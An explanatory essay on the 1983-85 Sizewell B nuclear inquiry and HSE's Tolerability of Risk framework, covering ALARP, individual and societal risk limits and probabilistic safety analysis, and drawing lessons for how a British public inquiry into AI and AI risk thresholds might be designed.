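# The Sizewell B Inquiry and the Tolerability of Risk as a Precedent for AI

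## How the Sizewell B inquiry led to a published standard of tolerable risk

The Sizewell B inquiry was a British public inquiry into a plan to build a nuclear reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, presided over it from 1983 to 1985 and recommended that the reactor go ahead. He also recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator that then licensed British nuclear plants, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. HSE published them in 1988 as *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (the Tolerability document) and revised the document in 1992. Its framework now underlies British regulation of workplace risk in general.

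### The inquiry and its recommendation on risk

The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state-owned body that generated electricity for England and Wales, applied to build a pressurised water reactor. In this design, water under high pressure carries heat away from the nuclear fuel. The technology was American, and Britain had no power station of that type. The proceedings ran from 11 January 1983 to 7 March 1985, according to *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (Layfield, 1987).

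The inspector at such an inquiry hears the evidence and makes a recommendation, but a minister decides, in this case Peter Walker, the Energy Secretary. According to Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament, Walker told MPs that Layfield had heard 340 days of evidence, with help from four assessors and a small secretariat, and had needed until December 1986 to write the bulk of his report. The report ran to 3,000 pages, according to The Scientist's *Panel Backs New British Reactor*. Walker let the House of Commons debate it on 23 February 1987 without giving his own view. He then granted consent in a decision letter dated 12 March 1987 (Hansard, 1994).

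The fourth of Layfield's 13 recommendations has had the widest effect. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) quotes his request that HSE "formulate and publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of individual and social risk" that nuclear power stations pose to workers and the public. He argued that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and that the public had too little information to understand how the regulator judged nuclear safety. He wanted HSE to start by publishing a document for the public, experts and Parliament to respond to.

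HSE regarded this attitude, and the word "tolerable" in particular, as new. Until then, the size of industrial risks had tended to be a matter for experts. Many of them believed that the figures were too uncertain and difficult for most people to grasp. Others said openly that ordinary people only wanted to believe there was no risk, and that public discussion would provoke objections to things that did not really bother anyone. HSE replied that many people were bothered about nuclear power, had become more so since Layfield wrote, and ought to have an accurate account of the risks and how the industry controlled them.

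### From the recommendation to the 1992 document

Layfield had asked for the consultation as a matter of high priority. In January 1987, the MP Simon Hughes asked whether HSE could carry it out before the Commons debated the report (Hansard 1987), but HSE did not. In December, nine months after Walker's consent, the energy minister Michael Spicer told MPs that HSE planned to publish a discussion document in the new year (Hansard 1987). The government therefore approved Sizewell B without the published standard that the inquiry had called for.

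The Tolerability document appeared on 4 February 1988. When Walker approved the reactor, he had promised to promote public discussion of nuclear safety. The government presented the document to the House of Lords as a contribution to that discussion, and readers had until 6 May to comment (Hansard, 1988). In November the Health and Safety Commission, the body that oversaw HSE, published every comment it had received.

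The next big nuclear inquiry, into a proposed power station at Hinkley Point in Somerset, put HSE's document to a harder test. HSE gave evidence there on the tolerability of risk (Hansard, 1989), and the inspector, Michael Barnes QC, examined the document closely. He largely accepted it as a clear and accurate account of the risks and of the standards HSE applied, though he proposed stricter figures for a new station.

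HSE revised the document in 1992 to take account of public comments and both inquiries. John Rimington, its director general, chaired the working group, whose outside advisers included a psychologist, a specialist in software reliability and the chairman of an industrial gas company. The Commission decided to publish the new version in the same series as the Safety Assessment Principles, the detailed criteria that HSE's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII) used to judge reactor designs. Layfield had also recommended a review of these criteria. Inspectors' criteria therefore had to follow from a statement of aims that any member of the public could read and dispute. HSE left it to Parliament and the public to decide whether nuclear power was worth its risks.

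### What the terms mean

HSE wrote for general readers and took many of its examples from ordinary life. It used **risk** to mean chance and consequence together. Chance alone is probability, like the odds on a horse. In common speech, "risk" often emphasizes the consequence. A spectator who says "that's risky" as a steeplechaser approaches a high fence may think a fall unlikely but know that it would be nasty. A full statement of a risk has to include the event, its probability over some period, and how bad it would be, so HSE concluded that no single quantity can express a risk.

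Most of the probabilities at issue are yearly and very small. In a given year, a person in Britain has about a 1 in 10 million chance of being killed by lightning and about a 1 in a million chance of being killed by a gas fire or explosion at home. To illustrate such numbers, HSE explained that a pound of sugar holds roughly a million grains, so a chance of 1 in a million is the chance of picking out one particular grain.

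**Tolerability** means "a willingness to live with a risk so as to secure certain benefits", with confidence that someone is controlling it properly. People keep a tolerable risk under review and reduce it further when they can. A risk is **acceptable** when they will take it more or less as it stands. Road traffic is a fair example of a tolerable risk. It killed more than 5,000 people a year in Britain when HSE wrote, and people still used the roads, but with caution and under laws and road designs meant to reduce the deaths. Lightning is close to being acceptable, since beyond a few simple precautions the danger does not change how anyone behaves.

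These examples leave out who chooses a risk and who benefits from it, which matters a good deal for a reactor. A pedestrian decides for herself whether crossing the road is worth the danger, but a dam endangers the people near it while largely benefiting people further away. Risks and benefits can also fall on different generations. HSE also accepted that people may reasonably dislike one hazard more than another that is equally likely to kill them, because they dread it, cannot escape it or do not believe the experts. For these reasons, it held that society has to settle such questions through public discussion, representative institutions and the law, as it settles other large redistributions of burdens and benefits. Layfield had made the same argument about public opinion but explained it less fully.

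**Individual risk** is the yearly chance that a particular kind of person comes to harm from a particular source. HSE pointed out that a national average risk of death from hang-gliding of 1 in 20 million would be meaningless because hardly anyone hang-glides; the useful figure is the risk to those who do. For an industrial plant, analysts imagine someone who lives at a given spot and follows a given pattern of life. They estimate how often each important failure would occur, how much material it would release, where the weather would carry that material and what harm the resulting dose would do. They then add up the results to get that person's chance of harm in a year.

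**Societal risk** covers what a major accident would do to society as a whole. Chernobyl killed people, but it also disrupted the surrounding region, destroyed a source of electricity and caused fear in several countries. People also tend to take one event that kills many more seriously than the same number of separate deaths. HSE described how one might, in principle, put the whole of this into a sum:

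- the human cost, with an allowance for the extra aversion to many deaths at once
- the monetary cost of the emergency, the lost plant and the unusable land
- the political cost of shock and disruption

HSE used "detriment" to mean the cost of an accident multiplied by its probability. The detriments of large, middling and small accidents could then be added up and weighed against the benefits of nuclear power. HSE conceded that the calculation would raise many questions, since it needs a price for a human life and for a political crisis. Societal risk has always been a less settled measure than individual risk. A neighbour of a plant wants to know one number, but a society deciding whether to have such plants needs something closer to a table of possible outcomes and their likelihoods.

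### The three regions

HSE combined these ideas with an existing duty in British law. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, whoever controls a work activity must reduce its risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or **ALARP**. An employer may refuse a safety measure because of its cost only if that cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The Tolerability document set this duty between two boundaries. The resulting diagram has three regions, with risk rising from bottom to top.

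| Region | The risk | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Too high to justify in any ordinary circumstances | The activity may not go ahead, whatever its benefits |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Worth bearing for a benefit, but only under control | The employer must go on reducing it until a further step would cost grossly more than it is worth |
| Broadly acceptable | Insignificant beside the other risks of life | The regulator asks for no further reduction, so long as the risk really stays that low |

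Within the middle region, the effort HSE expected of employers depended on the level of risk. Just below the intolerable level, it expected considerable effort even for a marginal improvement, while towards the bottom it might not be worth spending anything. The upper boundary therefore marks the worst that HSE would allow rather than how safe a plant should be. An operator that stays below it must still show that it could not reasonably do better.

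The boundaries and the duty also differ in legal force. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear regulation as a separate body in 2014, states in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that no law requires a risk to be tolerable or broadly acceptable. Tolerability is a policy that inspectors use to decide where to direct their attention, while "reasonably practicable" is a legal duty that applies in all three regions. An operator whose risks are broadly acceptable will hear less from the inspector but must still meet that duty. Some radiation dose limits do have statutory force, but they come from separate regulations.

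### The spread beyond nuclear power

By 1992 HSE was already applying the approach to other major industrial risks, though not always with the same limits, since some hazards are easier to tolerate than others. In 2001 it generalised the framework in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which explains how HSE makes decisions about workplace hazards of every kind. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical hazards, describes the 2001 publication as a further development of the ideas in the Tolerability document. HSE's *Evaluation of reducing risks, protecting people* states that the 2001 publication underpins all of HSE's regulatory activity. In June 2025 HSE was moving the framework onto its website and did not intend to change the principles.

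ONR, the nuclear regulator, still places the tolerability of risk "at the heart" of its own framework and repeats the 1992 distinction between tolerable and acceptable almost word for word. Its security decisions instead rest on a qualitative assessment of threats, because ONR does not think numerical estimates can capture an intelligent adversary's planned actions in the way they capture many safety risks.

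The framework is now under review. The government set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to look at the cost and pace of nuclear regulation. In November 2025 the taskforce argued that the government should define the national standard of tolerable risk instead of leaving it to individual regulators, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The government then promised an independent expert panel on how the nuclear sector interprets the framework, according to UK Parliament. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* gave June 2026 as the panel's deadline and said the government would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation.

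At the end of July ONR (2026) was still waiting for the panel's findings. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) keeps the three regions and the boundaries from 2001. The Taskforce complained that regulators had become too conservative in applying the framework. Its remedy would let ministers, rather than the regulator, decide how much risk is tolerable, which reopens the question Layfield raised in the 1980s of who should make that decision.

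The Sizewell B inquiry could serve as a model for a public inquiry into AI, in which an inspector examines the evidence in the open before a government decides. The tolerability framework could guide how AI risk thresholds are set, which state how likely a harm of a given severity may be before a developer has to reduce the risk or stop.

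## Holding a public inquiry into a hazardous technology, and into AI

No well-known proposal for a public inquiry into AI appears to be modelled on either the Sizewell inquiry or the 1977 Windscale inquiry into reprocessing nuclear fuel. Even so, anyone designing an AI inquiry faces much the same choices that ministers and Layfield faced in the early 1980s, beginning with what kind of inquiry to hold.

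### Three kinds of British inquiry

| Kind | What prompts it | Who runs it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning inquiry, such as Sizewell B | An application for consent | An inspector whom a minister appoints | Advice on the application, which the minister then decides |
| Statutory inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 | Usually a disaster or scandal | An independent chair whom a minister appoints | Findings and usually recommendations |
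| Parliamentary committee inquiry | The committee's own choice of subject | MPs or peers | Reports to Parliament |

Most public inquiries now investigate something that has already gone wrong. *Public inquiries*, a guide by the British think tank the Institute for Government, notes that the government regards "preventing recurrence" as their main purpose. An inquiry under the 2005 Act can compel people to testify and hand over documents. Ministers can also set up a non-statutory inquiry, which lacks those powers. A bill before Parliament would oblige officials and public bodies, but not private companies, to assist non-statutory inquiries. A non-statutory inquiry into AI would therefore depend on developers cooperating voluntarily.

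Parliament's current inquiry into AI is of the third kind. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the inquiry began on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The committee immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. It then heard from senior officials and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

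Like other Commons committees that shadow a government department, the committee can send for persons, papers and records. It cannot itself punish anyone who refuses, and it cannot compel a witness who stays abroad to attend. Ministers can make decisions without waiting for its report. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said officials had admitted that the government had still not decided how or when to act on AI safety.

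### The decision at stake

The CEGB applied for consent in January 1981. Suffolk County Council and the district council objected, and the Energy Secretary appointed Layfield to hold an inquiry, according to The National Archives' *Sizewell B Inquiry*. The CEGB needed both the minister's consent and a separate licence from the NII before it could build, so it had good reason to cooperate. It published its case and agreed to pay most of the inquiry's running costs. Layfield's advice could also change the project directly. He recommended against a second access road to the site, and Walker refused permission for it, according to Hansard (1987).

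The most serious weakness in the comparison with Sizewell B is that an AI developer may need nobody's consent to train or release a model. It can also do the work in another country and offer the model to British users over the internet. A company that is not seeking consent has little reason to open its files to an inquiry, and a minister who receives a critical report may have no power to stop the project.

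In 1987 Sir Eldon Griffiths, an MP who lived near Sizewell, asked how rejecting the reactor would protect Britain from similar French reactors on the Channel coast. According to Hansard, Stanley Orme, Labour's energy spokesman, conceded that Britain could do nothing about those. Refusal would at least have kept a reactor out of Suffolk, but stopping a British AI developer might achieve much less, because a foreign company could supply an equivalent model to the same users.

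An AI inquiry therefore needs to inform another decision that the government controls. It could advise on a bill, on conditions for selling AI services in Britain, or on which systems public bodies may use. The Commons committee is already examining the protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, so its findings could reach ministers while they can still change the law. A planning inquiry into a data centre would be closest to Sizewell in form, but it would mostly examine the effects of a building, and the developer could train the same model elsewhere.

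### The terms of reference

Energy Secretary David Howell set out a broad list of relevant matters, including the need for the station, its safety, its waste, and local effects on everything from fisheries to housing (Hansard, 1981). The following January, an MP asked whether objectors could argue that the money would be better spent on insulating homes. Howell's successor, Nigel Lawson, said the inquiry would cover this too (Hansard, 1982). In the same statement, however, he said the government was convinced that nuclear power had an increasingly important role. Another MP called him prejudiced for saying so before the inquiry had begun.

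For *Sizewell B* (1988), the main academic study of the inquiry, O'Riordan, Kemp and Purdue did five years of research, attending the major events and interviewing the leading parties. They asked whether the inquiry had been full, fair and thorough, as its minister had promised, and tried to explain "why the final political decision was so inevitable". If the outcome was inevitable, the broad hearings gave objectors a chance to be heard but little chance of winning.

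Howell defended the inquiry's wide terms of reference in 1987 because they had given Parliament a comprehensive report to debate. The wide terms also seemed likely to save time later. Walker said the inquiry had established the full facts and arguments about this type of reactor, but he would not promise that later inquiries would be narrower.

An AI inquiry should examine need and alternatives as well as safety, as the Sizewell B inquiry did. It would need a narrower subject than "AI", such as systems that act without supervision in public services. The government should also state at the start which of its policies are open to challenge, so that witnesses do not spend months arguing against a settled decision.

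### Questioning the evidence

The Sizewell B inquiry followed the adversarial procedure of ordinary planning inquiries, in which opposing parties present their cases and test each other's evidence. O'Riordan, Kemp and Purdue (1988), in *The Tactics of the Sizewell B Inquiry*, describe how Layfield added his own investigations to this procedure. For example, he brought in the Cambridge Energy Research Group to compare the costs of nuclear and coal power independently.

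These investigations had some effect. *Institutional adaptation in the UK nuclear technology industry*, a paper on how the CEGB responded to criticism, found that the board had changed its plans for managing the project and choosing future reactors. The management of the licensing process also changed. Layfield had ordered investigations in all three areas.

The economist John Kay was much less impressed. In *Meeting of closed minds*, he argued that Layfield had to adjudicate between the parties when he should have been able to investigate for himself. In Kay's account, the CEGB's computer model set the terms of the debate, and its assumptions about fuel prices and building costs were unrealistic. One CEGB witness spoke of "closed expertise", meaning matters that only the CEGB was competent to judge.

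Kay somewhat understates what the inquiry uncovered. Layfield found that the CEGB had significantly overestimated future oil and coal prices, though he still concluded that the reactor was probably the cheapest option. Ministers shelved plans for more nuclear stations about three years later, when the industry had to account for its costs more frankly in preparation for privatisation.

Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, made a more fundamental objection in *Science and Law as Conflict-Resolving Institutions* (1983). He argued that legal procedure is a poor way to settle scientific disputes because it breaks them into separate factual questions. In his example, from the Windscale inquiry, objectors wanted to show that the authorities had done too little research on contamination in the Ravenglass estuary, near the plant's discharge pipe. They asked a government scientist whether anyone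 had ever taken certain measurements, and he said no.

Roger Parker, the judge in charge, took this as an allegation that the air was unsafe. He adjourned the inquiry and demanded immediate measurements. The results were well below official limits, and critics accused the objectors of scaremongering. The original complaint, about whether the authorities were checking thoroughly enough, was forgotten. In *Rationality and Ritual*, his book on Windscale, Wynne criticised such hearings more generally as rituals whose rules and scope the authorities impose.

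Kay wanted an inquiry that was better at finding facts, while Wynne's example shows that an inquiry can establish a fact without addressing the concern that was raised. An AI inquiry would face both problems. Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, so the inquiry would need technical staff who could run their own tests. But if a witness complained that a company ignored warnings from its safety staff, a good score on a safety test would not address the complaint. The chair would need to examine how the company makes decisions, using internal records and testimony from former employees.

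Under the rules for statutory inquiries, the inquiry's own counsel does most of the questioning, and other participants generally need the chair's permission to ask questions. In a Commons committee, only the MPs ask questions. For an AI inquiry to be as adversarial as Sizewell's, its organisers would have to arrange for outside experts to challenge the companies' witnesses.

### Paying for the objectors' experts

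The objectors at Sizewell had to pay their own costs. They argued for public funding at a preliminary meeting in June 1982, and Layfield passed their arguments to Lawson (Hansard, 1982). Lawson refused. He had said earlier that he knew of no precedent for such funding, though one MP told him there were some.

By March 1986 the inquiry had cost the Department of Energy about £890,000 to run, according to Hansard (1986), and the CEGB was to pay another £2.3 million. These figures exclude what the parties spent on their own cases. O'Riordan and colleagues put the minimum cost at £25 million, about eight times the running costs, and thought it might be five times higher if one believed the CEGB's economic arguments. A minister later gave the official cost as £2.5 million (Hansard, 2002), but accepted that the full cost was several times that.

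When O'Riordan and colleagues published their findings, The Independent ran the headline *Government should pay inquiry objectors* (1988). Kay's account suggests that money alone might not have been enough. He thought the main campaign groups had nothing useful to add on the business case, and that they found the inspector's consultants more threatening than helpful.

Funding independent experts still looks like the right choice for an AI inquiry, given how much more the companies can spend. The funding should pay for specific technical work, and the experts should also have access to the models, because even a well-paid expert will struggle to challenge a company's published reports if they can read nothing else.

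### Finishing the regulator's assessment in time

According to Hansard's *Pressurised water reactors*, an MP assumed in 1980 that the inquiry could not start until the NII had given the reactor qualified approval. Orme later told the Commons that a select committee had recommended licensing the reactor before the inquiry, and that the government had accepted this. Lawson's timetable of January 1982 was less demanding. The CEGB would publish its safety report by the end of April and the NII its report on safety issues by the end of June, leaving everyone six months to read them before the hearings.

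The full assessment was far from finished in time. Layfield wrote that "the examination of safety was not exhausted" and that the design was still incomplete, in a passage an MP read out in Parliament (Hansard, 1987). The NII was short of staff, and its chief inspector told MPs in January 1987 that it had chosen to delay assessments of new projects rather than lower its standards. In April, after Walker had given his consent, the NII and the CEGB were still finalising the safety report needed for the licence, according to Hansard (1987).

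*Sizewell B nuclear inquiry*, a journal article that reviewed the first year of hearings, reported that the approach to safety review limited what objectors could examine in the design and encouraged them to raise general issues that largely could not be resolved. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate's later licensing decision gave the public some protection against an unsafe design, but it came too late for anyone to test it at the inquiry.

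The problem would be worse for AI, because developers may replace a model before anyone has finished assessing it. An inquiry could instead examine how the developer tests each new model and decides whether to release it. An independent body should finish assessing at least one current model before the inquiry opens. Otherwise, witnesses would again argue in general terms about a system that no such body has examined.

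### How long to sit

The inquiry heard 195 witnesses over 340 days. Lawson had refused to set a time limit and left that decision to Layfield. Layfield delivered the last sections of his report in January 1987. The process took just over six years from application to consent.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, more than a year after the hearings closed, and fossil fuel prices fell. Orme argued that the inquiry should at least have reopened to consider the disaster. Walker relied instead on the NII's chief inspector, who advised that Chernobyl was a different type of reactor under weaker regulation and did not affect Layfield's conclusions. Walker also checked the economic case against lower coal prices and found that Sizewell B was still the cheapest option. By then, however, the Cambridge group had concluded that governments could no longer rely on nuclear power being cheaper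 than coal. The objectors had no further hearing at which to question this new evidence.

Parliament has since replaced such inquiries for large infrastructure projects with examinations that rely mainly on written evidence and last at most six months. Other public inquiries launched since 1990 have taken just over three years on average, according to the Institute for Government, with statutory ones taking twice as long as non-statutory ones.

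Three years is too long for an inquiry into current AI systems. The Commons committee plans to keep its inquiry open and publish focused reports as it finishes each piece of work, which suits the subject better. A statutory inquiry could do the same, with a fixed deadline for each report and a rule for recalling witnesses when important new evidence appears. It would be less thorough than the Sizewell inquiry, and the chair would have to limit it to a few questions.

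### Who must answer the recommendations

Walker had to give the parties reasons for his decision, and he accepted the substance of Layfield's formal recommendations. He did not have to rule on Layfield's less formal proposals. Hansard records that by December 1987 the government could tell MPs what had happened to many of the recommendations and who was responsible. The NII had turned two of them into conditions of the site licence. The CEGB had invited nearby parish councils to nominate members of a local liaison council, and Suffolk County Council was considering alternative routes for lorries.

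This worked because the CEGB needed a licence and the NII could attach conditions to it. An AI company would not have to follow an inquiry's recommendations unless a regulator had the power to impose them. The Inquiries Act does not require ministers to accept recommendations, or even reply to them. An AI inquiry should therefore address each recommendation to a named body, and the government should promise in advance to answer each one by a set date. The Commons committee has said it will track its recommendations and return to unanswered questions, though it can only press for action.

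### Whether the inquiry brought the public in

Layfield received more than 4,000 letters of objection and held most of his hearings in Suffolk. The Spectator's *Decide for Sizewell* (1987) said he had represented the objectors well, doubted that he had left out any reasonable objection from 16 million words of oral evidence, and compared this favourably with the way France treated protesters.

A public inquiry can report objections fairly and still reach few people. O'Riordan and colleagues, who watched the Sizewell B inquiry closely, called it "so unknown to the ordinary public". Some local people took part, but national groups such as Friends of the Earth led the opposition. The review of the inquiry's first year judged the proceedings objective and accurate but doubted that they allowed real public participation.

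Even fewer took part in HSE's consultation on the Tolerability document, with only 24 organisations and individuals sending comments (Hansard, 1988). The Health and Safety Commission also consulted its expert committee on nuclear safety, and agreed with it that the proposed levels of risk should be tolerable for the new reactors if strict regulation continued. Sources differ on when the Commission published the comments. One gives November 1988, but the energy minister told MPs it was 9 January 1989 (Hansard, 1989).

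Layfield had wanted the judgement of tolerable risk to be based on public opinion, but 24 responses could not show what the public thought. The reactor itself had drawn well over a hundred times as many letters. Campaign groups may have encouraged many of them, but people probably also find it easier to respond to a plan for a particular place than to a general standard. An AI inquiry that wants the public's views should seek them out. It could pay a randomly selected group of people to hear the evidence and then ask them about specific cases, such as whether a hospital should let an AI system prescribe drugs without a doctor's approval.

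## Setting the limits and applying them to a reactor

HSE based its limits on risks that people in Britain already ran, rather than asking the public to name a tolerable level. It then estimated how much risk a reactor would add, compared the estimate with the limits, and considered whether the operator could reasonably do more to reduce the risk.

### Limits for individuals

HSE started with workers. The highest risk of death that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year, except for fishermen and a few small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers. HSE therefore took 1 in 1,000 a year as the highest risk a worker should bear for any large part of a working life.

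It called for a limit at least ten times lower for the public, because workers know about the risk and have some choice about taking it, whereas a plant's neighbours have no choice and some are unusually vulnerable. The limit for the public near any large industrial plant, nuclear or not, was therefore a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year.

Barnes, the inspector at the Hinkley Point inquiry, had proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE replied that this was what would make one new station acceptable to him, not a reason to impose the same limit on every factory in the country. It kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit and adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because they could broadly achieve it. Barnes had also suggested an average of 1 in 5,000 for a plant's workers. HSE left this to managers as a check, since an operator could lower the average by counting more people who never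 go near the radiation.

| Who bears the risk | Yearly chance of death | What HSE compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| A worker: upper limit | 1 in 1,000 | High-risk jobs in industries such as mining |
| A member of the public: upper limit for any large plant | 1 in 10,000 | Dying in a traffic accident |
| A member of the public: benchmark for a new nuclear station | 1 in 100,000 | Barnes's figure for Hinkley Point |
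| A member of the public: broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million | Electrocution at home |

To apply these limits to a reactor, HSE had to convert radiation doses into chances of death. It put the risk of a fatal cancer at 5 in 100,000 per millisievert (mSv). A worker who received 20 mSv every year, the most that new guidance allowed, would be at the 1 in 1,000 limit. The average nuclear worker received about 1 mSv, which gives a risk of 1 in 20,000. This method somewhat overstates the harm from radiation because it treats a cancer death late in life like a fatal accident, although the cancer typically shortens life by about 15 years and the accident by about 35.

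A more serious objection is that HSE compared imposed risks with chosen ones, such as those that miners are paid to take. HSE responded with the tenfold reduction, but it did not calculate the number ten, and another regulator could have defended twenty or fifty. The choice matters less for a new station. A man of 40 had about a 1 in 600 chance of dying within the year, and a plant at Barnes's benchmark would raise that by less than 1 per cent.

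### The limit for a major accident

A reactor could meet all these limits and still have an accident that killed hundreds of people and left land unusable. HSE had no agreed way to add up such losses, so it looked for other disasters of similar size.

One was a major accident at Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames. Improvements made after an HSE survey cut the calculated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. The other was a flood in London. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year.

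HSE concluded from these that people would tolerate a risk of at most about 1 in 1,000 a year for a disaster they could hardly avoid, and would want 1 in 5,000 if possible. People might reasonably demand a lower risk from nuclear power, which the country could choose not to have.

For the comparison, HSE picked a nuclear accident that would kill between 100 and 1,000 people, immediately or through later cancers. It estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would be about as likely to cause such an accident as the Canvey installations were to cause the accident considered there. For each reactor, that is a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 250,000 a year.

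In 1988, HSE had set a limit for the whole country. One considerable accident in 10,000 years, from any reactor in a modern programme, would be just tolerable. With 20 reactors, each could have used up 1 in 200,000 a year. The 1992 edition dropped this in favour of a limit for each plant, though HSE did not give a figure for it when explaining the change. It gave three reasons:

- Nobody knew how risky future designs would be.
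- Competing companies would propose stations one at a time.
- Whether the total was tolerable would depend on the benefits of nuclear power and on the alternatives, such as burning more fossil fuel.

A limit for each plant is easier to enforce than a national limit, because an inspector can hold one operator to it, while no single operator controls a national programme. But it does not cap the total risk. If every plant just meets its limit, doubling the number of plants roughly doubles the chance of an accident somewhere. HSE accepted that there must be some maximum tolerable number of reactors but could not say what it was. Its calculation also left out the French reactors whose accidents could affect southern England.

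The Canvey benchmark has its own weakness. The figure of 1 in 5,000 is the level of risk engineers had achieved at an existing site, and nobody had asked the residents whether they would tolerate it. HSE defended the benchmark on the grounds that public inquiries, ministers and Parliament had all examined the Canvey work in detail.

Government advisers on dangerous substances then used Canvey to judge the risks of transporting them. They took a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of 500 deaths as the limit for a local community and extended it to accidents of other sizes. Their rule was *F* × *N* = 0.1, where *F* is the highest acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills at least *N* people. The yearly chance of an accident that kills at least 1,000 people could therefore be up to 1 in 10,000. The rule made no allowance for the public's aversion to large accidents, which HSE had included in its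 own account of societal risk.

### Estimating the chance of an accident

The designers of the first nuclear stations could not calculate the chance of a serious failure and relied instead on very strong components and several layers of protection. By 1992, analysts were using **probabilistic safety analysis**. They list every fault they can think of that might start an accident, then draw branching diagrams of what could happen next, depending on which safety systems work. They give each branch a probability, using failure records where these exist and engineers' judgement where they do not. A full analysis covers many thousands of possible sequences of events.

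NII assessors wanted the chance of a large radioactive release to be no more than 1 in 10 million per year of reactor operation, so far as was reasonably practicable. For a smaller but still severe accident, the figure was 1 in 1 million, and no single sequence of faults was to contribute more than 1 in 10 million.

HSE gave a simplified example. Suppose the main pumps that feed water to the boilers fail once in 100 years, which could make the reactor overheat. The reactor should then shut down automatically, but the shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. The chance of both failures in a given year is

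1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000.

The assessor would accept this, unless something that stopped the pumps could also disable the shutdown system.

Even after a successful shutdown, the fuel keeps producing heat, and an emergency water supply has to remove it. If one emergency system is not reliable enough, the assessor may insist on two. A power cut could stop both if they ran on electricity, so the assessor may also require one to run on electricity and the other on steam.

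Suppose, using invented figures, that each emergency system fails once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. Combined with the pump failure, that gives a chance of 1 in 100 million a year. If a power cut disables both systems once in 10,000 times, the chance rises to about 1 in 1 million a year, ten times too high for a single sequence. The second system is then of little use unless it has a different source of power.

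People can defeat several safety systems at once. At Three Mile Island in the United States, operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, staff removed one safety device after another to run a test. Analysts have good data on simple slips, but too few cases of serious misunderstanding to estimate how often it would happen at a particular plant. They can still say which of two designs protects better against such misunderstanding and put an upper bound on the risk it adds.

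HSE concluded that good design could keep human error and similar factors from raising the chance of a large release as much as tenfold. In 1988, using calculations that took little account of human error, it had estimated the risk from 20 reactors at about a tenth of Canvey's. In 1992, after accounting more fully for human error, it estimated that the risk from 20 to 50 reactors was about the same as Canvey's.

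HSE held that nobody could justifiably claim a software failure rate lower than about 1 in 10,000 demands, where a demand is each time the plant calls on the system. Testers cannot try every combination of inputs, and a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification does not help if the specification is wrong. Writing two versions independently helps less than one might expect, because different programmers tend to make some of the same mistakes.

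In the pump example, a shutdown system that relied on software alone would raise the chance of an accident from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million. HSE therefore insisted that modern British plants back up the computer with a simpler, hardwired system. In principle, even a backup that failed one time in ten would bring the chance back down to 1 in 10 million, if it failed independently of the computer.

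Critics can fairly say that figures like 1 in 10 million are falsely precise. No one can check them by observing a reactor for 10 million years, and analysts may have missed an accident sequence altogether. HSE agreed that it would be wrong to take such numbers literally. It took 1 in a million to mean a chance about a hundred times smaller than the chances people can judge from experience, such as that of dying on the roads in a given year. It thought the analysis was valuable mainly because it made engineers search the design systematically for weaknesses.

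That is a good defence of the analysis as a way to improve a design. It is less convincing when an operator uses the result to show that a plant meets a limit. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, a plant whose estimated risk is a third of the limit may still exceed it.

### Deciding what is worth spending

An operator that meets the limits must still reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The test of gross disproportion comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the judgment, which requires the owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and to show "a gross disproportion between them".

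To put a price on safety, HSE used the Department of Transport's value for preventing one road death, then £660,000. Such values are based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £6.60 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay £660,000 to prevent one expected death. HSE regarded the figure as a minimum. The department had chosen it from the bottom of the range researchers had found, and people may pay more to avoid a death they particularly dread.

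Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying because of it, which is the upper limit for the public. A new safety system would halve that risk for 40 years.

- **Lives saved:** 1,000 people × 1/20,000 a year × 40 years = 2 expected lives
- **Value:** 2 × £660,000 = £1.32 million

The operator can refuse the system only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the £1.32 million benefit. According to ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry that the cost could be up to three times the benefit for workers. For the public, he suggested about two times where the risk was low and around ten where it was higher. The neighbours are at the upper limit, so the operator might have to spend up to £13.2 million.

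These multipliers are rules of thumb. The courts have never fixed a number, and HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis tells inspectors to judge each case separately. The same guidance effectively discounts future safety benefits by 1.5 per cent a year, which would reduce the £1.32 million to about £990,000. But the example leaves out the costs of evacuation and clean-up, which could be very large after a nuclear accident.

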